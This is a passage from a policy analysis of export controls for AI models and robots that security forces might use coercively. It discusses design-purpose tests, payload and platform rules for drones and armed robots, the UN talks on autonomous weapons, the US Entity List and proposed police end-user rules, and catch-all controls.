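The company could avoid most of this by selling the ministry the original model and leaving the ministry's staff to fine-tune it. The staff might not need to do that, since a capable model can often sort informers' reports given a few pages of written instructions. In both cases the company has exported general-purpose software, and the ministry does the coercive design after the export.

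The main weakness of any test based on design purpose is that a product designed for general use is not specially designed for any particular one, however useful it is to a secret police force. BIS illustrates release 5 with a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft. The release makes sense for such a part, because a part that fits many products usually contributes little that is special to any one weapon. The reasoning fails for AI models, because their generality is much of what makes them useful for coercion. The same model can transcribe and translate phone calls, summarise a suspect's messages and write the arrest report.

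The test also gives developers an incentive to put coercive functions into products with many other uses. A control-list entry can easily cover a small company's program that only matches faces in crowds. A larger company that offers the same function as one of several hundred in a general product has a much better argument for release from control. If regulators relied on design purpose alone, they would make coercive functions harder to control.

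Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI observe that the surveillance tools on the EU's control list are really "single-use" products, designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been unwilling to list tools with a large civilian market, for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The design test has therefore worked mainly on products whose purpose was clear, so its past successes are little guide to facial recognition.

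Defining controlled technology by its design purpose remains useful as long as security services buy finished systems, as the customers of FinFisher and Hacking Team did. A ministry that needs a vendor to connect its cameras, databases and software has to buy a system whose purpose is visible. That need is probably shrinking, because general-purpose models can write much of the connecting software.

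Drafters can strengthen the test in several ways. The Wassenaar wording for software, "specially designed or modified", suits AI better than "specially designed" alone, because fine-tuning is clearly a modification. The American releases apply only to the term "specially designed", so they would probably not exempt a modified model. An entry could also state that a fine-tuned model, or a general model sold with instructions and connections for a listed function, is a separate item from the original model. Brockmann suggests adding entries for sensitive technologies such as face recognition, with parameters for training data and models. One such parameter might be whether a data set pairs camera images with government identity records, which a regulator could check by examining the data, without asking what anyone intended.

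None of these changes would cover a ministry that buys the unmodified model and writes its own instructions. The seller may have designed nothing for the police, so a regulator who wants to control that sale has to look at the buyer or what the buyer plans to do.

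## Classifying robots by body, payload and autonomy

A robot's body is a poor guide to whether anyone will use it against people, though governments have listed robots and drones by physical features for decades. Robots look easier to classify than AI models because they have a shape, a weight and a battery, while a model is a file with no visible purpose.

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. A photograph in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) shows a US service member patrolling Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with a prototype. The Department of Homeland Security has tested Ghost's robots for patrolling the Mexican border. At a trade show in October 2021, a partner company exhibited one with a remotely operated rifle on its back. Similar machines from Boston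 Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics use their legs and motors in much the same way to walk around industrial plants, reading gauges and looking for leaks.

### The munitions-list entry

Wassenaar members keep a munitions list alongside their dual-use list, and each state copies it into national law. Entry ML17.e in the UK government's version covers robots, their controllers and their "end-effectors", meaning the grippers and tools at the end of an arm, if they meet any one of these descriptions:

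1. Their makers specially designed them for military use.
2. They have hydraulic lines with protection against ballistic fragments, and their makers designed them for hydraulic fluid with a flash point above 566°C.
3. Their makers specially designed or rated them to work in an electromagnetic pulse, such as the one from a nuclear explosion.

The first is the design-purpose test, which has the same problems here as elsewhere. The last two are form-based tests that an engineer can check, and almost no civilian robot would meet them.

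The list's definition of "robot" seems to be based on industrial robots. It defines a robot as a multifunctional "manipulation mechanism" that can position materials, parts or tools in three dimensions, has at least three servo-devices, and lets its user change the program. A note excludes mechanisms that a person can only operate manually or by remote control.

The entry therefore covers a programmable arm that an army orders for loading shells, but it probably misses the machines most people think of first. A legged patrol robot without an arm does not manipulate objects. A bomb-disposal robot has an arm, but the note excludes it if an operator steers it throughout. In July 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying about half a kilogram of explosive to kill a gunman who had killed five officers.

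Other munitions entries cover ground vehicles and drones that makers have specially designed or modified for military use, so a legged robot with a factory-fitted rifle would need a licence. An ordinary robot that an army buys unchanged would not meet that test. Neither would one built for a prison service, because guarding prisoners isn't a military use.

### Range and payload limits for drones

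The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 states that began in 1987, has the best-known numerical limits for drones. Its strictest category, Category I, covers complete unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting them. The founders were worried about nuclear missiles, and 500 kg was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Category II includes other drones with a range of at least 300 km, which members may license case by case.

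| Drone | Payload and range | MTCR treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (US) | About 1,700 kg; 1,850 km | Category I |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | About 150 kg; over 3,000 km one way | Category II |
| Small racing-type drone carrying explosives | 1 or 2 kg; 10 to 20 km | None |

The TB2 drone has struck targets in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Its radio link usually keeps it within about 300 km of its operators, but the MTCR defines range as the distance a drone can fly one way on full tanks, regardless of its radio link. Small explosive drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, yet they fall far below the MTCR's range and payload thresholds.

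The Wassenaar dual-use list sets lower thresholds. It covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI's Mavic 3, a camera drone that both armies in Ukraine have used for scouting, appears to fall just outside the list because it can stay up for about 46 minutes but its maker rates it for winds of only 43 km/h.

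One MTCR entry classifies drones by payload. It covers drones of any range that can fly themselves or fly out of the operator's sight, if they carry a system for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol. The entry was meant to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, but the definition of aerosol includes pesticides, so it also covers large crop sprayers.

The United States found the Category I limits inconvenient when China, which isn't a member, began selling armed drones to countries that Washington had refused. In July 2020, after failing to persuade the other members to change the limits, the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. This includes the Reaper, which cruises at about 370 km/h. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales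 of crewed military aircraft.

One member reinterpreted the 500 kg payload limit without changing its wording. There was a decent argument for this, since the limit measured suitability for delivering a nuclear warhead, which a slow drone does poorly. Governments had ended up using it to decide who could buy surveillance aircraft and weapons for killing individuals. But the episode also shows that a government that wants a sale can get around a precise limit.

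### Platform, payload and software

A rule about robots can apply to the platform, the payload or the software. The platform is the machine that moves. The payload is what it carries, such as a camera, weapon, restraint or electric shock device. The software includes whatever selects a person and determines what the robot does next.

Suppose a company sells the same legged robot to four customers. The robot weighs 50 kg, carries 10 kg and walks for three hours. It has no control-list entry of its own, so any licence requirement depends on what the company adds to it.

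| Customer | Payload | Software | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline operator | Thermal camera | Flags leaks | Perhaps the camera, if it takes more than nine images a second |
| Border force | Ordinary camera and loudspeaker | Matches faces and follows people | Perhaps the software in the EU; probably nothing in the United States |
| Riot police | Launcher for electric shock darts | None beyond remote control | The launcher |
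| Army | Rifle on a bracket | Finds and tracks soldiers | The rifle, the bracket and the software |

The pipeline operator might face more paperwork than the border force, because good thermal cameras are on the dual-use lists and software that identifies and tracks people has no clear entry there. The cameras are listed because armies use them. The software's functions are Grades 1 and 2 in the working list of coercive functions.

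Payload rules work best where the payload has few other uses. The UK list covers "gun-mountings", which it defines as fixtures designed to mount a gun on a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. Nobody has to prove a military purpose, and an inspector can recognise the mounting. The EU's ban on certain spraying equipment for drones works the same way.

Even payloads can be ambiguous. Bomb squads use disruptors, short barrels that fire a jet of water to break up a bomb before it goes off, but these can also fire shotgun shells. In 2022 police in Oakland, California, considered using a robot-mounted disruptor this way, then dropped the idea. The UK entry for parts of electric shock weapons also leaves a gap because it covers only components for portable devices. The maker of a launcher that works only when bolted to a robot could argue that it isn't portable.

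For software, the most useful existing text is entry ML21.c of the UK list, which covers software specially designed or modified so that unlisted equipment can perform the military functions of listed equipment. Targeting software that turns an inspection robot into a weapon should fall under it, even if the company ships the software separately. Under a note to the entry, a general-purpose computer with such software installed counts as the listed equipment. A drafter could copy this entry almost word for word, replacing "military functions" with a list of coercive ones. That would cover the border force's software, which is the weakest point in the table.

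The platform can still matter. In September 2024 police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas at an armed man outside a motel, then drove it onto him to hold him down. Classifying the robot by its payload would miss the second use. But a rule covering every machine heavy enough to pin someone would also cover forklifts and robot lawnmowers.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter against arming robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. They would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments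 use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

The letter didn't define a weapon or provide for monitoring or penalties, and Ghost Robotics didn't sign it. It was still an unusual step for companies that wanted government customers. The pledge based its restriction on payload, so Boston Dynamics could keep selling its legged robot, Spot, to the police.

New York's police brought back the robot dog Spot in April 2023, two years after public protest made them return an earlier one. The Los Angeles city council accepted one for its police in May 2023. In March 2024, Massachusetts state police sent a Spot into a house where a man had barricaded himself, and he shot it three times. That is probably the strongest argument for police robots, since the bullets might otherwise have hit an officer.

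The pledge had less effect on what buyers did. In 2024 an American company called Throwflame began selling the Thermonator, a flamethrower on a legged robot that looks like one of Unitree's. That May, at an exercise in Cambodia, Chinese soldiers showed a legged robot firing a rifle, and observers thought it was also a Unitree machine. Unitree said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That may be true, because anyone can buy these robots through a dealer. Meanwhile US Marine special forces were testing Ghost's robots with a gun system that uses AI to spot targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person.

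A company other than the manufacturer often adds the weapon to a platform, so a manufacturer's promise covers only the first sale. An export rule that applied only to manufacturers would have the same weakness.

### Laws on armed robots

American lawmakers have mostly regulated what the robot carries. In 2018, Congress banned civilians from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration allows it, and set fines of up to $25,000. The term covers any device or substance that is used to cause death or serious injury, or is "readily capable" of causing it. Because the definition includes capability, it covers home-made devices that no list would mention.

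One adjective changed the scope of North Dakota's law on armed police drones. A 2015 bill would have barred police drones from carrying any weapon, but legislators narrowed it to "lethal" weapons before it passed. This left the police free to use drones with electric shock devices or pepper spray, which are the payloads that should worry a regulator concerned with coercion.

A 2023 Massachusetts bill, which Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported, defined a robotic device broadly, as a machine that moves and operates at a distance from its operator through commands, sensor data or AI. It would have banned making, selling or using such a device with a weapon, and it counted stun guns, chemical irritants and rubber bullets as weapons. It would also have banned using a robot to threaten or physically restrain someone, which would cover the robot's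 body as well as its payload. The bill made exceptions for the military and its contractors. It didn't pass in that session and doesn't seem to have become law since.

California's 2021 law on military equipment is in force and takes the platform approach. For listed equipment, police must have a public policy and win approval by a vote of their local governing body. The list includes unmanned, remotely piloted, powered ground and aerial vehicles, whether or not they carry anything, so it covers many harmless machines, but the law doesn't ban them. In San Francisco, it forced a debate that might not otherwise have happened. In November 2022 the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. A week later, after protests, they reversed the decision. The police had said they would use explosives and had no plans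 to use guns.

### Autonomous weapons defined by function

All of these laws apply whether or not a person is steering the robot. International talks on "killer robots" have instead focused on what the weapon does without a person.

States have disagreed for years about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. China's 2018 position was far narrower. It required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it started and that the weapon could learn by itself in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so armies would give up almost nothing under a ban on that basis.

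A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft in its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as one or more weapons that work as a unit with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if its user chooses to destroy objects or injure people without killing them.

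Of a robot's three parts, this definition covers the payload and software together but not the platform. Whether the platform is a legged robot, a truck or a fixed post makes no difference, which seems right. The definition excludes unarmed robots, however advanced their software.

Shortly before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the definition. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he said that everything in it depends on what a system "is capable of", that the design's purpose and the system's primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals in those terms. An army therefore couldn't escape the definition by showing that the makers built a weapon mainly to work under human control, if the weapon can also work without it. This reading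 closes the gap that general-purpose design creates in export law.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets and a class. A weapon appears to fall outside the definition if officers choose the particular formation it attacks, but it falls inside if they give it a category of targets and it decides which ones to attack. A similar distinction would be useful for arrests, to separate sending a robot to detain a named person from sending it to find anybody who looks like a protest organiser.

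The text has two limits as a model for regulators. First, it depends on the absence of a human operator, but a remote-controlled robot that fires electric shock darts is coercive even if an officer presses the button every time. Export rules should therefore treat autonomy as a reason for stricter review rather than as the threshold for control. Second, the text concerns war. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, while earlier versions covered all international law. International humanitarian law does not cover police work in peacetime.

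Human Rights Watch adds that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the report, and that it lost its references to design and development. That matters for exporters because a company still has choices during design and development. The December draft had also asked states not to transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which was the closest it came to an export control.

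### After the November conference

The next step was a review conference of the whole convention in Geneva in November 2026. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were among the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so that majority wasn't enough. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

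*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two in the morning that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and both phrases were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports the account's main point. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

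There is an agreed description of an autonomous weapon but no agreed rule about it. An export regulator can already use the description, because a national control list doesn't need Russia's consent.

### When the controlling software is general-purpose

The distinction between payload and software assumes that somebody writes software for the robot's job. This is becoming less true because developers can now connect a general-purpose language model, the kind people use to write emails and code, to a robot and let the model give the commands.

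In robot tests by the AI company Anthropic, results depended heavily on how researchers connected the model to the machine. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks by supervising a pretrained controller, a separate program that can already move the robot. Humanoids still needed such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, identifies delays between commands and unreliability as further limits, though a security force might tolerate failures that a factory wouldn't, particularly if the people harmed can't complain. The essay predicts that developers will overcome both limits and that general AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot.

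In such a robot, neither program is a coercive product. The controller keeps the machine upright, and the model does whatever its user asks. A paragraph of instructions in English may be what makes the robot look for a particular person. The UK list might cover that paragraph, because it defines a program as a sequence of instructions in, "or convertible into", a form that a computer can execute, and instructions to a language model arguably fit. But the definition was not written with such instructions in mind, and a buyer can write the paragraph after delivery.

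That leaves the payload as the firmest basis for regulation, at least for robots that need a weapon bolted on. A humanoid with working hands could pick up a police force's existing rifles, batons and handcuffs, none of which the robot's maker would have supplied. The signatories of the 2022 pledge promised to explore technical safeguards. An obvious one would be software that stops the hand from gripping a gun, but it would work only until the owner replaced it.

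## Controlling who receives the technology

An interior ministry can buy a general-purpose AI model and an unarmed humanoid robot without buying anything on a control list. The ministry is much easier to identify than the technology, because its name, address and power to arrest people stay the same when its staff write new instructions for the model. A regulator can therefore base the licence requirement on who the customer is. The United States has kept a public list of restricted foreign customers since 1997, and in 2024 it proposed restrictions on a general category of customers that would have covered whole police forces.

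### The Entity List

Each entry on the BIS Entity List gives a recipient's name, aliases and address, the items that need a licence, and how officials will treat applications. For most recipients, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods such as desk lamps, which could otherwise go to almost anyone without a licence.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. It doesn't have to find that the recipient broke any law. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI, and six other firms in South-East Asia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would help divert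 advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any diversion had happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The US government created the Entity List to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 28 Chinese organisations to it on human rights grounds. BIS linked them to the surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty were the region's police authority and bodies under it. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 entities for human rights reasons without needing a definition of surveillance software.

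Adding a company to the Entity List can change its behaviour if it depends on American suppliers and customers. In February 2024 BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian company whose network equipment the Egyptian government had used for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries, and BIS removed it that October. Hikvision has been on the list since 2019, yet its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to about 89 billion in 2023. It might have grown faster without the listing, but it clearly found other suppliers. The list restricts only what a company can buy, so Hikvision can still sell cameras to any police force that wants them.

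### Defining the police by their powers

A list of 103 names is very short compared with the number of police stations in China alone. Eleven of the 22 comments in BIS's 2020 inquiry favoured controls on uses and users over product lists. Those commenters wanted officials to weigh the item, the use and the customer together, but to focus on the customer if they had to choose. A list entry for face recognition, for example, might have covered the cars that carmakers were developing to unlock for a familiar face.

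In July 2024, BIS proposed requiring a licence for sales to "foreign-security end users", which it defined as bodies with powers to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. The definition would have covered bodies from national ministries to town police stations. BIS also listed forensic laboratories, genomic data centres, prisons, labour camps and re-education facilities as examples of others that perform these functions.

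These powers match the coercive functions in the working list fairly well. Monitoring covers identifying and tracking people, searching overlaps with intrusion, and the rest correspond to detention and force. A definition based on powers also still applies after a reorganisation, because a renamed police bureau can still arrest people. Its weakness is the word "monitor", which, read literally, could cover a tax office or an agency that inspects restaurants.

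BIS excluded ambulance, fire and rescue services, but some cities run these from the same department as the police. Officials would have considered each sale to such departments individually, to avoid delaying lifesaving equipment. BIS wanted the same review for equipment that protects people at airports and railway stations.

Officials would have reviewed each application for an "unacceptable risk" that the sale would enable human rights abuses, and refused by default if they found one. They could have approved items for public health or safety, or for other uses that don't affect human rights. The only licence exception was for certain government shipments.

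The requirement would have covered any item on the Commerce Control List if the exporter knew it was at least partly for such a body in an embargoed country or a state sponsor of terrorism. These countries included China, Russia, Venezuela, Cuba and Iran.

| Buyer | Purchase | Licence under the end-user rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Police station in a Chinese city | Ordinary laptops | Yes, because laptops are on the Commerce Control List |
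| The same police station | EAR99 software that ranks suspects for arrest | No |
| Private company running a data centre for the Chinese police | Servers | Yes, if the exporter knows about the police work |
| Fire brigade in a Chinese city | Rescue drones | No, though another rule might apply |
| Police command centre in Kyrgyzstan | Face recognition software | No |

The first two rows show the main design fault. *Footnote Frenzy* (National Law Review, 2024), a law firm's chart of the new categories, shows that the licence requirement for foreign-security bodies left out EAR99 items, which have no entry on the control list, though the requirements for military and intelligence bodies included them. Software for choosing whom to detain has no entry, so the foreign-security requirement would usually not have covered it unless it contained encryption that put it on the list. That requirement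 therefore relied on the product list, the part of the system that works least well for general-purpose AI. A rule aimed at AI would have to cover unlisted software too.

The proposal was stronger on remote access. It would have required Americans to get a licence before giving "support" to any security body that BIS had named with a special footnote on the Entity List. Support included performing a service they knew might assist the body. An American company that let a named police force use a model on the company's servers would probably have needed a licence, even though it exported nothing. But the requirement covered only named bodies, and BIS never named any.

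BIS never finalised the proposal, which would have added the end-user rule as section 744.25 of the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy*, a copy of the rules that the site last checked in July 2026, has no such section. An older rule does treat national police forces in a few countries, including China, as military end users, but for most of those countries it covers only a short list of items.

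### Objections from both sides

Many exporters had asked for controls on customers, but they disliked BIS's version. The National Foreign Trade Council (2024), a US business group, objected that BIS's two companion proposals created four overlapping categories for military, military-support, intelligence and foreign-security end users. BIS had settled one overlap by putting police who are part of an army into the military category. But it had not said whether the foreign-security category included courts and justice ministries, which matters because some justice ministries run prisons.

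The council also complained about the work involved, since a company that never expected to deal with the police would still have had to check every customer, often in countries with little public information. The objection has merit, because a small software firm can't easily find out who uses a data centre in Chongqing.

Controls based on who the buyer is also affect harmless purchases. The council gave the example of a medical institute belonging to Cambodia's armed forces, which treats civilians as well as soldiers. A rule on military customers could delay its patients' care. The council suggested exempting hospitals, publishing a list of approved ones, or restricting only those that BIS had named on the Entity List. The University of California, in *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16498 (89 FR 60998) & 2024-22145*, supported the proposal's aims but likewise asked BIS to exclude low-risk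 organisations.

Exporters seem to like controls on customers mainly when the government identifies the customers to be restricted. They have a good case, since officials have intelligence that companies lack. But once the government publishes a customer's name, that customer also knows to buy through somebody else.

Ten rights groups welcomed the definition and its inclusion of contractors, but thought it applied to too few countries. Their joint letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2024), cites a police command centre in Kyrgyzstan that was expanding its use of face recognition. Kyrgyzstan had recently agreed to share data with Russia, which might help Russia find draft evaders and anti-war activists. The end-user rule wouldn't have applied because Kyrgyzstan is not under a US arms embargo.

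The groups asked BIS to use the wider set of countries it had proposed for intelligence agencies. Otherwise a seller might need a licence to supply a country's intelligence service but not its local police, even though the two could share equipment. The wider set would have added Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Kyrgyzstan. It would still have left out Uganda, another of the groups' examples, where the government used face recognition to find people who had protested against the arrest of an opposition candidate.

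### Police forces in friendly countries

An arms embargo is a poor proxy for police abuse because governments impose and lift embargoes for many reasons. In November 2025 the State Department took Cambodia off its list of embargoed countries, and BIS followed in February 2026. Under the 2024 proposal, the licence requirement for Cambodian police would have ended with the embargo, regardless of how the police behaved.

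The controls never covered friendly governments. In March 2020 India's home minister told parliament that face recognition software had helped police identify more than 1,100 people after riots in Delhi. The police had searched images from voter and driving licence records. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. An American company could have sold such software to either police force without a licence, even under the proposed face recognition entries, because the crime-control column exempts India, Hungary and 36 other countries.

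Exempting listed countries undermines much of the logic of a rule based on powers. These exemptions can be defended on the grounds that India and Hungary have courts and elections, and that requiring a licence for every friendly police force would overwhelm officials with applications. But regulators could keep the definition worldwide and vary the strictness of review by country, so that a sale to Hungary's police would get a quick check instead of none.

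### Names, subsidiaries and owners

The effectiveness of a listing depends on which organisation it names. For years BIS applied the Entity List only to the organisations named on it. Before SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong in 2021, it told investors that the restrictions applied to its Beijing subsidiary and not to other companies in the group.

A listed organisation can also use another name. China's National University of Defense Technology was on the Entity List when it bought chip-design software from the American company Cadence under the name "Central South CAD Center". According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and accepted penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The listing was useful only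 because investigators could show what Cadence's staff knew. BIS tried to anticipate this problem in the Megaspeed entries by naming seven companies in three countries and giving "7Road International" as an alias for two of them.

In September 2025 BIS tried a broader solution, the Affiliates Rule. Any company would face the same restrictions as its listed owners if one or more of them held at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed firm owned 30% of a subsidiary and another owned 25%, the subsidiary would be covered because their combined stake was 55%. The US Treasury has long used a similar test for sanctions. Because the rule depends on ownership rather than names, a listed company can't avoid it by registering a new subsidiary. It could still avoid the rule by selling shares until its stake fell to 49%, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a red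 flag.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China. Just before that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. BIS didn't say that the test had failed, and six weeks is too short to tell. But the suspension shows that a control on customers is easy to trade away, perhaps because everyone knows which country's companies it affects.

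The same pressure may have affected the list itself. BIS added 143 entities in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Megaspeed's listing was the first since October 2025.

China uses recipient lists too. In June 2026 its commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use items to ten American organisations, including Teal Drones and Jaia Robotics. The ban also applies to people in other countries who pass on Chinese-made items. The ministry said it was responding to the US adding Chinese firms to a list of military-linked companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The National Foreign Trade Council had warned in 2024 of retaliation.

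For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now looks at where a customer's parent company is based. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, November 2026) requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, such as China. Suppliers must investigate who owns or controls the data centre's customers. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by renting chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. But the rule treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese police contractor alike. BIS exempted only commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

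### Who buys surveillance AI

Controls on American exports have little effect if the buyer can buy elsewhere. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of about 1,600 cross-border deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made about 200 of the face recognition sales and American companies about 130.

They then compared buyers by type of government. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy face recognition from China, but showed no such preference for American face recognition or for other advanced Chinese technologies. They were also more likely to buy Chinese face recognition in years of unrest at home. The timing suggests that many governments wanted it for political control, though it can't prove this in any single case. The records count publicly reported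 deals, so secret purchases are missing and a small pilot may count as much as a national system.

An earlier study by the same group, *AI-tocracy*, used Chinese public contracts that show what each agency bought. Local police bought more face recognition after unrest in their area, and those purchases seemed to reduce later protests. If these findings are right, regulators would have good reason to re-examine pending licence applications from the local police after a protest.

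Democracies buy this technology too. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found from public sources that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Feldstein counted legitimate uses as well as abusive ones, so the figures don't measure how far repression has spread.

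American companies did matter at an earlier stage. Over 25 years, they sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, according to a 2025 Associated Press investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most of the firms that answered said they had followed US export rules, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*. Many of them probably had, which suggests the rules were too weak. Chinese suppliers have since built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it.

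A US rule on police customers would probably have done the most good twenty years ago. It could still work where American companies lead, as they do in the strongest AI models. It can also cover some foreign-made goods. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software made in Germany for Huawei, because their production had relied on American technology. But a police force that wants ordinary face recognition can buy it from a supplier that needs nothing from the United States.

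### Listing companies instead of defining AI

In August 2023 the Biden administration ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. The Treasury considered applying them to AI systems whose "exclusive" or "primary" use was military, intelligence or mass surveillance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that officials would find such systems nearly impossible to identify. For instance, the language-learning app Duolingo and the defence contractor Palantir were both using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

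CSET proposed banning investment in named companies, whatever technology they made. The Treasury already had a list of Chinese military and surveillance companies, which it hadn't updated since 2021. CSET wanted officials to revise it regularly, add companies such as iFlytek and the chip designer Cambricon from other US lists, and include any firm at least half owned by a listed company. Investors would know which companies to avoid, and officials wouldn't have to keep revising technical thresholds. CSET accepted that companies would change their names and that officials would be playing "whack-a-mole". It suggested that investors also report other AI deals, so that the Treasury could catch some that the list missed.

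The Treasury's final rule of October 2024, by contrast, defined the banned AI investments by intended use and training compute, with a general limit of 10^25 operations.

CSET's proposal suits investment better than exports. An investor usually studies a company for months before buying a stake, while a software company may have thousands of customers whom its staff never meet. The proposal also names developers, but the developer may not be the problem. A security service can use a new reseller to buy a model from a company that nobody has reason to list. In that case, neither the product nor the names on the contract will alert the exporter, but the customer's statements about its plans might.

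## Catch-all controls on intended use

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when somebody intends a forbidden use. It gives legal force to knowledge that a control list cannot capture, such as when a customer tells a seller that it wants software to find opposition activists. Governments wrote most of these rules to stop weapons programmes, and have only recently applied them to repression and AI.

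### From chemical weapons to surveillance

In the 1980s Iraq bought much of the equipment for its weapons programmes from Western companies, and a good deal of it was ordinary industrial equipment that wasn't on any export control list. Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta with help from a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, and called it a pharmaceutical factory. Longer lists wouldn't have helped much, because a nerve gas plant needs pumps and valves much like those in a pesticide factory.

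In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It led the United States to require licences for unlisted goods that an exporter knew were for chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. Germany adopted a catch-all soon afterwards, and the EU included one in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994. By 2021, according to SIPRI, EU law had three catch-alls, including one on parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 of the 2021 regulation added the catch-all on repression.

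Every catch-all control defines the items it covers, the use it forbids and what triggers it. The American weapons rules cover any item subject to the EAR, so they would apply even to an office chair if the exporter knew that a missile designer would use it at work. Article 5 covers far fewer items, only those specially designed for covert surveillance.

Either the exporter's own knowledge or a notice from the government can trigger a catch-all control. BIS can notify one company through an "is-informed" letter, or all exporters by changing the regulations. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published general rules on such chips.

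### What an exporter has to know

Since 1996, the EAR has defined knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, note that the American law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, and they expect BIS to enforce the EAR's test in the same way.

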